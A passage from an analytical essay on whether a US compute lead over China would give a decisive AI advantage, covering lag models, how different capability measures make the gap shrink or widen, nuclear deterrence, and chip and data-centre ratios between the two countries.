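Luck weakens this result. Suppose Leader is five points ahead on average, and luck typically shifts the difference in scores by five points (one standard deviation of a normal distribution). Leader then wins 84% of contests. If the lead shrinks to one point and the luck stays the same, Leader wins 58%. Without luck, Leader would win every time in both cases. A very small lead is therefore decisive only if luck has very little effect on the outcome, which is true of few wars.

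### Does the leader cross first?

If the compute ratio stays constant and both developers use the same methods, Leader crosses any threshold a year before Follower. However, differences in efficiency between real developers can reverse the order for a particular model.

The leader might also fail to notice its advantage. According to Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, no one knows, and perhaps no one can know, the threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. A government that needs six months to recognise what its companies' models can do loses half of a 12-month lead. This is one reason Mitre wants military operators to experiment with the models and look for routes to a wonder weapon.

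The decisive capability might also depend on more than the model. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimates that ten times the compute gives a lead of one to two years. The essay describes a Chinese strategy of accepting such a lag in models and putting AI into robots, drones and factories faster than the United States can. If the decisive capability is a large, well-coordinated drone fleet, the country that already has the drones may reach it first with an older model. But Alexander argues that this strategy would fail if American models became superintelligent while Chinese ones were still approaching that level.

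### Three months or five years

Suppose Leader reaches a capability threshold in month 0 and Follower reaches it in month 12, and each then deploys the capability at a steady rate. Fully deploying a tool for breaking into computer networks might take three months, while rebuilding a country's arms factories around AI might take five years.

| | Three months to full use | Five years to full use |
|---|---|---|
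| Leader reaches full use | month 3 | month 60 |
| Follower gets the capability | month 12 | month 12 |
| Follower reaches full use | month 15 | month 72 |
| Largest gap in use | 100 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| How long that gap lasts | 9 months | 48 months |

In both cases, Leader's extra use adds up to 12 months of full use that Follower doesn't have. But with the hacking tool, Leader has full use for nine months while Follower has none. With the factories, Leader is never more than a fifth of the programme ahead. A lead of that size could be worth a great deal of money, but it would rarely be enough to defeat a rival.

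Follower can also make up for a late start when a technology takes years to adopt. If it converts its factories in four years instead of five, it finishes in the same month as Leader. With the hacking tool, Follower would finish nine months after Leader even if it adopted the tool instantly.

Disagreements about small leads are therefore often disagreements about which column applies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, says that a government can field new AI capabilities "in weeks, not years", and gives autonomous targeting, finding software vulnerabilities and coordinating swarms as examples. According to the paper, the policies it recommends could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, so that China would match the models of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic sells AI in competition with Chinese developers and would benefit from these policies. The claim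 about speed is still plausible for finding software vulnerabilities, because both the tool and the target are software. It is plausible for swarms only if the military already has the drones, the communications and people trained to use them.

Anthropic's claim is also weaker than Bostrom's. Anthropic expects a continuing contest in which a large lead would be "enormously advantageous", but no point at which one side has conclusively won. A government could accept this without believing that any single threshold is decisive.

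### How much progress fits into the lag?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, makes an argument that doesn't depend on any particular weapon. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI speeds up progress to 10 to 100 times its rate in the Industrial Revolution, 30 years of progress at the old rate will take between four months and three years. At 30 times the old rate, Leader's 12-month lead would be worth 30 years. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30% or more, but said he was not very confident in the argument.

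The argument is weakest in assuming that the lag stays at 12 months. If both developers speed up 30-fold, the lag shrinks to about 12 days and the lead gives Leader no greater advantage than before. Kokotajlo's argument requires Leader to speed up without Follower catching up any faster.

Kokotajlo gives two reasons to expect this. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which won't become 30 times as fast. Leading projects can also run for years on money from investors or governments, so they needn't sell products that rivals could copy. In Kokotajlo's simple model, each project can use its own secret discoveries and everyone's published ones. If Leader makes 12 secret discoveries a year, Follower makes 10, and the rest of the world publishes 100, Leader's advantage over Follower grows by two discoveries a year, even though Leader makes only a small share of the world's discoveries.

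The claim about leaks is reasonable, but the claim about money looks weaker now than in 2019. The leading companies need revenue to pay for their chips, and selling access to a model gives rivals outputs to copy. The analogy also holds only if factories speed up along with research. If ship designs advance by 30 years in one year, Leader still gets a new fleet that year only if its shipyards can build one that fast.

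The history of the atomic bomb offers evidence for both sides. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project and still took four more years to build its own bomb, so theft doesn't always remove a lead quickly. But a lead becomes lasting power only if the leader is able and willing to use it, and those four years did not give the United States domination over the Soviet Union. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, but the American government never carried out such a plan.

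### Copying, deterrence and defence

Follower can try to catch up in less than 12 months. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have stayed close by smuggling chips, using foreign data centres and training on the outputs of American models, which is known as distillation. These methods shorten the ordinary lag, but they may fail when speed matters most. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, and a government with a decisive weapon would be unlikely to sell access to it. Follower would then have to steal the model itself quickly.

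Deterrence is a much stronger answer. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to let any country escape nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden weapons at the same time. The attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse all of it in the real world.

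A modest lead in reliability might do little to help an attacker. Suppose that an attack has 1,000 independent steps and that any failure lets the victim retaliate. If each step fails once in 1,000 tries, the attack succeeds 37% of the time. With the exponent of 0.155 used earlier, ten times the compute cuts each step's failure rate by 30% and raises the chance of success to 50%. Another tenfold increase raises it to 61%. Those odds are still too low for any sane government to risk retaliation against its cities. The steps in a real attack would not be independent, which makes the odds harder to calculate, and Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could estimate them reliably.

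The victim can also make the task harder. Fearon mentions decoys, random movements, and air-gapping nuclear command systems (disconnecting them from outside networks). A country facing a near-perfect missile defence could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's territory or hide nuclear torpedoes on the seabed.

Fearon concludes that nuclear weapons changed serious conflicts between great powers from "wrestling matches" into "auctions". The stronger side wins a wrestling match, so a small advantage in strength can decide the outcome, but a weaker side can win an auction if it is willing to run a greater risk of nuclear war. North Korea has less than a tenth of the population of the United States and far fewer warheads, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. In such a conflict, being ahead in AI no longer determines who wins.

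This is a good argument against a strategic monopoly, but many of the countermeasures take time, and Fearon concedes that their speed would depend on politics and organisation. If Leader can use a new capability in three months and Follower needs five years to build new launchers, Follower has to survive with the forces it already has. A nuclear power that spreads and hides its weapons well in advance is much safer than one that waits to see what AI can do.

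The argument is weaker against dominance below the nuclear level. Fearon accepts that whoever first exploits AI on the battlefield might seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or less important territory from one that has them. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A country that could find every intrusion in its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications could also greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least for a while. A war can end before a country that is 12 months behind catches up, and the new border can last for decades.

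In cyberspace, Follower may be hard to disarm for other reasons. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* (2026) regards China as an equal there, so China would not start from a position of weakness if its AI models were behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, think a country could protect itself by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter AI-enabled forces. They propose this to the United States as an alternative to an all-out race, but a country that was behind would have even more reason to do it.

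Follower could also act before Leader crosses the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country would sabotage a rival's AI project, by anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, if it feared that the rival would gain a strategic monopoly. They compare this threat of sabotage to nuclear deterrence and think it already restrains governments. If they are right, the case for a decisive lead is partly self-defeating, because the more plausible it becomes, the less likely Follower is to let Leader finish.

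That also makes false beliefs about decisive leads dangerous. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in RAND exercises who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have had to bypass the government's normal procedures. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the RAND and Perry World House collection, stresses that leaders will act on what they believe about AI's power. A small deficit could therefore cause a war even if it were too small to determine who won.

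### The slow-adoption reply

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology" comparable to electricity, reject the urgency behind the argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they describe a long causal chain between an increase in AI capability and its effect on society. Developers first have to turn models into useful products. People then have to learn to use the products, and organisations and laws have to change. Each stage has its own speed limits, which a more capable model does not remove.

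Narayanan and Kapoor offer some evidence for this. Nearly a year after reasoning models first appeared, hardly any ChatGPT users were choosing them, and use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began selecting them automatically. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. The two expect similar obstacles to limit self-improving AI systems, because a system cannot overcome obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design.

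The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related historical argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that dominating the newest industry matters less to a country's rise than spreading general-purpose technologies throughout its economy, which takes decades and many ordinary engineers. Germany led in advanced chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standardised manufacturing more widely. On this view, Follower could overtake Leader despite having slightly worse AI, if it used AI better.

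Some people who take sudden military advantages seriously accept much of this. Mitre told the Senate that, in the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. Anthropic considers the most capable models the most important part of the contest, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by integrating AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticizes the belief that the United States can "lock in" its lead through chips and cloud services, because this would require other governments to readily give up sovereignty for access to American technology.

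In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. The evidence from chatbots and air traffic control can't settle this, since it comes from AI that people have to operate. AI systems that could do whole jobs unaided might need less retraining and reorganisation, though they would still need permits, factories and customers.

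Even if AI spreads slowly through the economy, an intelligence agency could adopt it quickly, because a few hundred people can use a new hacking tool without hospitals or farms changing how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They explain that their argument about jobs rests on slow diffusion, whereas their argument about the misuse of AI rests on resilience, meaning many defences spread throughout society. So for a capability that takes three months to put to use, they have to show that Follower can defend itself. Slow adoption is a strong reply to the claim that a 12-month lead in models would bring economic domination, but a weak reply to the claim that it could bring a successful surprise attack.

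### When the follower crosses the threshold too

If the threshold stays fixed, Leader's monopoly ends after 12 months. Fogelson and colleagues' examples of such thresholds include reproducing a software vulnerability and guiding a novice through part of making a biological weapon. Once a model can do these things reliably, further improvement may add little to the harm, so Follower's model is soon about as dangerous as Leader's. Restricting Follower's compute then delays the danger without preventing it, and Leader's lead is decisive only if something irreversible happens during the delay.

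Leader can use the delay to raise the threshold, however. If its AI finds the flaws in its own software and its engineers fix them within the year, Follower's AI will find far fewer when it reaches the same level. Follower will then need a better model than Leader had a year earlier to do the same damage. Fogelson and colleagues note that the speed of an attack and its ability to adapt to active defenders may have no natural ceiling. For these abilities, the outcome again depends roughly on Follower's rank relative to Leader. How long Leader stays safe depends on whether it can repair systems as quickly as Follower learns to break into them, and attack and defence need not improve at the same rate as compute grows.

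## How the choice of measure decides the answer

The gap between the same two models can shrink on one measure, stay constant on another and widen on a third. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson and colleagues examine which kinds of measure lead to which result. In their analysis, as in *Meek Models*, the compute ratio rises without limit, so the follower is worse off than it would be at a fixed ratio.

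### Meek and mighty measures

The paper represents a measure as a function P(C), the performance a developer gets from C FLOP of effective training compute. P must be smooth and never fall as C rises. The second condition is reasonable because a developer whose larger model turned out worse could keep using the smaller one.

Suppose that both developers start with C0, and that their compute grows each year by a factor of b for the richer one and a for the poorer one, with b > a > 1. The measure is "meek" if

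P(b^t·C0) − P(a^t·C0) → 0

as the number of years t increases, whatever the values of a, b and C0. Every other measure that meets the two conditions is "mighty". On a mighty measure the gap doesn't have to widen, since it can also settle at a constant size.

On any measure with a ceiling, the gap between the two developers approaches zero as their compute grows. Performance never falls with more compute and can't pass the ceiling, so it must approach some highest value M. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both approach the same M.

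For measures without a ceiling, the boundary is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If P is exactly ln ln C, the gap after t years is

ln(t·ln b + ln C0) − ln(t·ln a + ln C0) → ln(ln b / ln a)

which is a positive constant. With the yearly growth of 14x and 3.92x used in "Meek Models", it is 0.66. A measure that grows more slowly than log log C is meek, and one that grows at least as fast is mighty. (The theorem also needs a technical condition that rules out measures whose growth keeps speeding up and slowing down.) Since going from 10^24 to 10^48 FLOP raises ln ln C by only 0.69, almost any unbounded measure that people use will be mighty.

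Fogelson and colleagues also prove that the classification is the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially. This slower growth delays convergence but doesn't prevent it.

These theorems describe the long run, which can be far away. The paper illustrates this with a developer who keeps the budget that bought the best model in March 2023, while the richest developers follow METR's trend of task horizons doubling every seven months. With the paper's constants, the gap in success on four-minute tasks peaks at about 10 percentage points around the start of 2025. On one-hour tasks it peaks at about 34 points in late 2026, and on four-hour tasks at about 47 points around the start of 2028. The gap in task horizon keeps growing, from about five hours in late 2026 to about 1,300 hours in 2031, by which time the gap in success on one-hour tasks has fallen to 7 points. The paper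 presents these figures as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

### The rule for a fixed ratio

The paper does not cover a fixed ratio. The derivation below is therefore not theirs, but it is short. Let S be the slope of P against ln C, meaning the performance gained per unit of ln C. Adding up the slope between Follower's compute and Leader's gives the gap:

P(C) − P(C/R) = (average slope between C/R and C) × ln R

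As both developers grow, they move along the curve but stay ln R apart in log compute. If the slope approaches s, the gap approaches s·ln R, so the gap closes if s is zero and becomes constant if s is positive. If the slope grows without limit, so does the gap. If the slope rises and then levels off, the gap widens and then levels off too.

The boundary at a fixed ratio is thus log C instead of log log C. Any measure that is meek when the ratio grows also converges when the ratio is fixed, because a growing ratio eventually exceeds any fixed one. The reverse isn't true, since if capability rises with the square root of log C, for example, the gap closes at a fixed ratio but grows forever when the ratio grows exponentially. Calling a measure mighty therefore doesn't tell us how the gap between Leader and Follower will change.

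Researchers can estimate the slope. It falls towards zero in the MMLU-Pro curve from *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, so the rule predicts that the gap on that test will close.

### Leader and Follower on six measures

The table compares the two developers in years 0 and 2. It takes loss from the formula in Gundlach and colleagues and assumes that horizons rise as the square root of compute, as before. Each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points to the capability index, and Leader's starting score of 130 is arbitrary. The benchmark is invented. Its accuracy follows a logistic curve in log10 C, centred on 24 with a slope of 1.5:

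accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5(log10 C − 24)))

This makes it steeper than WeirdML, where ten index points correspond to a slope of 0.8, but less steep than ARC-AGI, where they correspond to 2.1. The number of nines is log10(1 / failure rate) on the same benchmark.

| Measure | Year 0: Leader, Follower | Gap | Year 2: Leader, Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | 0.204, 0.291 | 0.087 | 0.100, 0.143 | 0.043 |
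| Benchmark accuracy | 50.0%, 18.2% | 31.8 points | 95.3%, 81.8% | 13.5 points |
| Capability index | 130, 120 | 10 points | 150, 140 | 10 points |
| Nines of reliability | 0.301, 0.087 | 0.214 | 1.324, 0.739 | 0.585 |
| Task horizon | 1 hour, 0.32 hours | 0.68 hours | 10 hours, 3.2 hours | 6.8 hours |
| Past a threshold at 10^25 FLOP? | No, no | None | Yes, yes | None |

The last row shows no gap in either year, but Leader crosses the threshold in year 1 and is the only one past it for a full year. The rule for smooth measures doesn't apply to thresholds because the gap there is all or nothing. A comparison at two dates can miss it.

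The accuracy row also depends on the dates, because the gap on a bounded test usually widens before it closes. If researchers replaced the test every year with a harder one on which Leader scored 50%, they would find a gap of 32 points every time. The gap on the newest benchmarks can therefore stay steady while the gap on each individual benchmark closes.

### One set of answers, several trends

Accuracy and nines are calculated from the same test results, but the gap in accuracy falls by more than half while the gap in nines almost triples. Follower fails 1.6 times as often as Leader in year 0 and 3.8 times as often in year 2, although both fail much less by then. The gap in nines eventually settles at 0.65, because near the top of the curve each tenfold increase in compute divides the failure rate by about 4.5. The ratio of the two models' odds of success is 4.5 throughout.

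Extra nines of reliability matter most when a job has many steps, because the chances of error add up. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives a formula for how often a person would have to check the work. To keep the chance of an undetected error below 10%, a person would have to check every 10 steps if the system gets each step right 99% of the time, and every 105 steps if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time.

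Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls the slow progress from one nine to the next the "march of nines". VentureBeat quotes him as saying, "Every single nine is the same amount of work." If "work" means time at a steady rate of progress, this is consistent with a log-linear relation, in which each nine requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

Real agents may not follow such a neat curve. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that reliability, which includes getting the same result on repeated attempts, improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose more. A task can be counted as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, or only if all of them do. If attempts are independent, the gap between Leader and Follower in year 2 is 0.6 points when at least one of three attempts must succeed, but 32 points when all three must. Users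 who can easily recognise a correct answer will therefore hardly notice the difference between the models, while those who have to trust every answer will notice it often.

Measures of skill in games diverge in the same way. The Elo scale is the logarithm of another measure, Bradley-Terry strength, which works like a number of lottery tickets. Each player puts its tickets into a draw, and the owner of the winning ticket wins the game. In Hex, ten times the training compute adds about 500 Elo points, so Leader has about 18 tickets for each of Follower's.

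Against a fixed opponent as good as Follower is in year 0, Follower wins 50% of its games that year and Leader wins 95%. By year 2, if neither has come close to perfect play, their win rates are 99.7% and 99.98%, so the gap has shrunk from 45 points to about 0.3. For the same play, the Elo gap is still 500 points, and Leader still wins 95% of its games against Follower. If the opponent has one ticket, Leader's advantage over Follower in tickets has grown from about 17 to about 5,300.

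### Differences, ratios and lags

Some of the disagreement is only about whether to measure the gap by subtracting or dividing. Leader's horizon is always 3.2 times Follower's, but the difference in hours grows tenfold in two years. Economists face the same problem when they measure the effects of policies. *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (2014) gives the example of a job-training programme that raises everyone's earnings by the same amount. Its effect on the logarithm of earnings varies, because the same sum is a larger proportion of a low wage.

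Ratios need a natural zero. A ten-hour horizon really is ten times a one-hour horizon, but an index score of 150 isn't 15% more capability than a score of 130, since the index's zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues connect the two scales with a fitted formula:

horizon = e^(3.69M − 4.58)

where M is a model's capability on their original scale. The formula explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of horizons. On that scale, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units, which makes the horizon about 4.2 times as long at every level. A constant gap on the index is therefore a constant ratio of horizons, and a widening gap in hours.

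If capability never stops rising with compute, there is always a scale on which the gap is constant. Scoring each model by the logarithm of the compute needed to match it always puts Leader exactly log R ahead. The existence of such a scale is therefore no evidence about the world. A scale needs some other justification, such as successful predictions or a connection to something people want.

Measuring the gap as a lag in time avoids the choice of scale, but the backward lag (the time since Leader was at Follower's level) can differ from the forward lag (the time Follower needs to reach Leader's level). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) also distinguishes the two. It estimates a backward lag of about 4.4 to 5.3 months for the Chinese model Kimi K3, and forecasts that two Chinese developers will match an American model from April 2026 about 8.6 and 8.8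 months after its release.

Today's forward lag is what the backward lag will be on the day Follower reaches Leader's present level. It equals today's backward lag only if the lag isn't changing.

If growth slows, the backward lag understates the wait ahead. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* used OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, to estimate that models would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. The estimate assumes that AI systems won't start a self-sustaining acceleration of research.

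### Which measure is right?

Fogelson and colleagues think the result "depends on how we value and measure AI capabilities". They give the example of two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code every few hours of work and wants as few errors as possible in each stretch. No stretch can be more than 100% correct, so this engineer's benefit has a maximum, and the engineer will eventually find little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest task the model can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. For that engineer, the better model keeps gaining value.

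Even a falling error rate can be the wrong measure, because the expected harm from errors can still rise. Fogelson and colleagues suppose that a model misbehaves in some proportion of cases and that the harm from each case grows as models become more powerful. If the proportion falls by 30% a year while the harm per case triples, the expected harm roughly doubles every year.

School test scores, like AI benchmark scores, only rank the test-takers, so any rescaling that preserves the ranking is admissible. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2012) re-examined evidence that the reading score gap between black and white American children grows in the first years of school. They found scales on which the gap didn't grow at all between kindergarten and third grade, and others on which it grew twice as much as on the published scale.

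They suggest three responses, all with counterparts in AI. Researchers can draw only conclusions that hold on every scale, as people do when they measure a lag in months. They can assume a shape for the underlying ability, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does with its logistic curve. Or they can tie scores to an outcome that matters, such as later earnings, which is close to what Fogelson and colleagues recommend.

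Tying scores to outcomes is the best of these for deciding how much a gap matters, but it is easy to abuse. Someone who wants to report a widening gap can usually find a use of AI that produces one, so the analyst should choose the use before looking at the scores. AI revenue, which Fogelson and colleagues call a "singularly important metric", is not a neutral unit, because it depends on competition as well as usefulness and a military capability may earn nothing.

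### Code review, cyber attacks and drug discovery

A bounded measure seems to suit code review. A reviewer looks for errors in a proposed change before it enters a program, and can find at most 100% of them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested how many known bugs AI reviewers found. Claude Opus 5's five highest-ranked findings covered 71.9% of them. Human reviewers had found half, but only because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and missed. As Leader and Follower both approach 100% on such a test, a company that wants to review a fixed amount of code has less and less reason to pay for Leader's model.

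However, the amount of code may not stay fixed. Suppose a company's code contains 100 bugs in year 0 and both models catch them at the accuracy rates in the table. Leader misses 50 and Follower misses 82. If AI is writing ten times as much code by year 2, there are 1,000 bugs, of which Leader misses 47 and Follower misses 182. The difference has grown from 32 missed bugs to 135, even though the gap in accuracy has shrunk. The gap therefore matters less than before if the company cares about the quality of each change, but more if it cares about the total number of bugs that reach its customers.

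Companies can also want different things from a code review, such as catching most defects or getting few useless comments. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), 78.0% of the comments from one commercial tool, Gemini Code Assist, were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of known defects. The best systems found about a third, well below the result for Opus 5, though the two tests used different systems and different sets of bugs. Both measures are percentages that cannot exceed 100%, so both gaps must eventually close. But because a tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other, rescaling one cannot produce the other, and even the lag in months could differ between them.

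Cyber attacks are a better example of how the purpose changes the result. If the accuracy figures in the table were instead the chances of breaking into a network, and attempts were independent, a criminal who needs to break into any one of 20 similar networks would succeed 98% of the time with Follower's model in year 0 and almost always with Leader's. For that criminal, the gap is already nearly zero.

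A government that wants to break into as many networks as possible cares about the number of successes. Suppose Leader can attack 1,000 networks in year 0 and Follower can attack 100, and both numbers rise in proportion to compute. In year 0, Leader breaks into 500 networks and Follower into 18. Two years later, the figures are about 95,000 and 8,200. The difference has grown from about 480 to about 87,000, while the ratio has fallen from 27 to 12. The difference can keep growing only while there are new networks worth attacking.

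Attack and defence may also improve at different rates. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that their classification can help predict whether an ability will spread to poorer developers, but can't determine whether that spread will help attackers more than defenders.

In drug discovery, people want different things from the same capability. A company may care mostly about patenting a molecule before its competitors do. That depends on rank, so even a small lead can be very valuable. A patient wants a drug that works, so if Follower's model finds one 12 months after Leader's, the patient's loss is a year's delay, which could be fatal or trivial depending on the disease.

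A health ministry might count the number of new drugs approved each year. That number has no obvious ceiling, but it depends on clinical trials as well as on AI. If each side can run only ten trials a year, the success rates in the table give Leader about five new drugs in year 0 and Follower about two. In year 2, they get 9.5 and 8.2. The gap shrinks because the number of trials is fixed. If both could run ten times as many trials by year 2, the same models would produce a gap that grows from about three drugs a year to more than 13.

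## How a tenfold chip advantage becomes a smaller effective advantage

The formulas for the capability gap and the lag start from a ratio of effective compute, which nobody has measured for the United States and China. Even the American advantage in chips ranges from twofold to 35-fold, depending on what one counts.

### The American advantage in chips

Many of the estimates are in H100-equivalents, which express other chips in terms of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates them by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform. A million chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 count as two million H100-equivalents.

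| What is counted | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of all data centres, 2026 | 56 gigawatts | 24 gigawatts | 2.3 |
| AI compute located in the country, since 2022 | 72% of world total | 10% | 7 |
| Training an early reasoning model | 4 × 10^25 FLOP (o1) | 4 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 10 |
| One of the largest AI data centres, late 2026 | 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 14 |
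| Main chip designer's output, 2026 | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | 26 |
| One developer's research compute, 2024–25 | $5 billion (OpenAI) | $141 million (MiniMax) | 35 |

The ratio of seven is probably the best single figure for the two countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* bases it on customs records and data on China's own production. The paper counts chips by location, so chips that Chinese companies rent abroad don't add to China's share.

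The ratio for all data centres is much smaller because it includes ordinary computing. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped over 1,000 Chinese facilities, after published estimates of China's capacity had differed by a factor of 15. Its total suggests that China is short of AI chips rather than buildings or electricity.

The ratio for new chips is much larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia this year, and that its best chip has a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. Huawei would therefore have roughly 25 times less compute to sell. Its main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese-made memory. But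 the ratio between the two companies doesn't measure the gap between countries, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese developers also use imported chips.

The best evidence on single sites comes from satellite images. Cottier and Bye (2026) used them to study Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They counted the cooling units on each building to work out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside, and looked for moving fans and water vapour to see which buildings were running. They estimated the campus's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as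 much. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but may have missed a larger one. Because sites can go undetected, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds.

The ratio for training runs is a rough one. Epoch AI calls its figure for OpenAI's o1 a "speculative guesstimate".

### Has the ratio been steady?

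A record of Chinese and American models is a test of the theories about a fixed ratio only if the ratio stayed fixed. The national shares cited so far give ratios of 5 (the AI Futures Project, for 2024), about 6 (Heim, in 2025) and now 7. Each source counted differently, which could easily explain the apparent slow rise.

China's official statistics suggest that its AI computing power roughly kept up with worldwide growth until recently. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026), a Russian report of Chinese government figures, says it grew 2.8-fold in the year to June 2026, to 2,185 exaflops (1 exaflop is 10^18 operations a second). Worldwide, the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*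 (2026) gives an official Chinese figure of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. The two Chinese figures come from different agencies and may not be comparable. If they are, China's computing power grew only 37% in the first half of 2026, or about 1.9-fold a year.

New chip supply and spending also suggest that the ratio is rising. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is about as large as the world's entire stock of AI compute at the end of 2025. If Huawei's chips were China's only new supply, China's stock would grow by less than 50% in 2026, while the world's would more than double. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in late 2025, McGuire reported that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, and cited a Goldman Sachs projection that this would rise to nine times by 2027.

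The leading developers' compute has been growing faster than China's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. It also finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Ho's tentative guess that the overall ratio has not changed much is reasonable for national stocks up to 2025. It is less convincing for 2026, and the ratio between the leading developers has probably risen. The last few years at best roughly match the case of Leader and Follower.

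### From a country's chips to a developer's research

A country doesn't train a model. One developer does, with whatever part of the country's chips it controls and doesn't need for its customers. The effective ratio between the two countries' best developers is therefore

effective ratio = chip ratio × ratio of concentration × ratio of research shares × ratio of efficiency

Concentration is the share of a country's chips that its best developer has. The research share is the fraction of those chips used to develop models, and efficiency covers methods and data. Each ratio is Leader's value divided by Follower's. If all three ratios equal one, a tenfold chip advantage gives a tenfold effective advantage.

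American AI compute is split among many companies and uses. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. Together they used a little over a quarter of the world's AI compute. Companies use much of the rest to serve other cloud customers or to select the ads and posts that people see on Google's and Meta's services.

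China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total at that time, including smuggled chips, which was only slightly more than OpenAI used. A Chinese project with all of the country's chips would therefore have had about as much computing power as the best-supplied American developer, even though the US as a whole had seven times as much as China. It would also have left no chips for anyone else in China.

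Chinese compute is also scattered. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes dozens of developers competing in what Chinese state media call the "Hundred Model War". The largest Chinese cloud company leases about a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity, according to Everlyn and colleagues. If it also had a fifth of the AI chips, which is only a guess, it would have had 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of OpenAI's total.

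Chip quality makes the ratio worse for China than the specifications suggest, at least for training. Huawei's Ascend 910C is 76% as fast as an H100 according to its specifications, but McGuire notes that DeepSeek's researchers measured 60%. Blablová and Rahman add that Huawei's software is unstable and poorly documented, and that over 90% of the Chinese language models in their data, which were released from 2017 to 2024, were trained on Western chips. Some companies save their Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's to serve users. That makes sense because serving users often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than how fast it can calculate. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's newest chip may match Nvidia's B300 per dollar on memory speed.

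### Research and serving users

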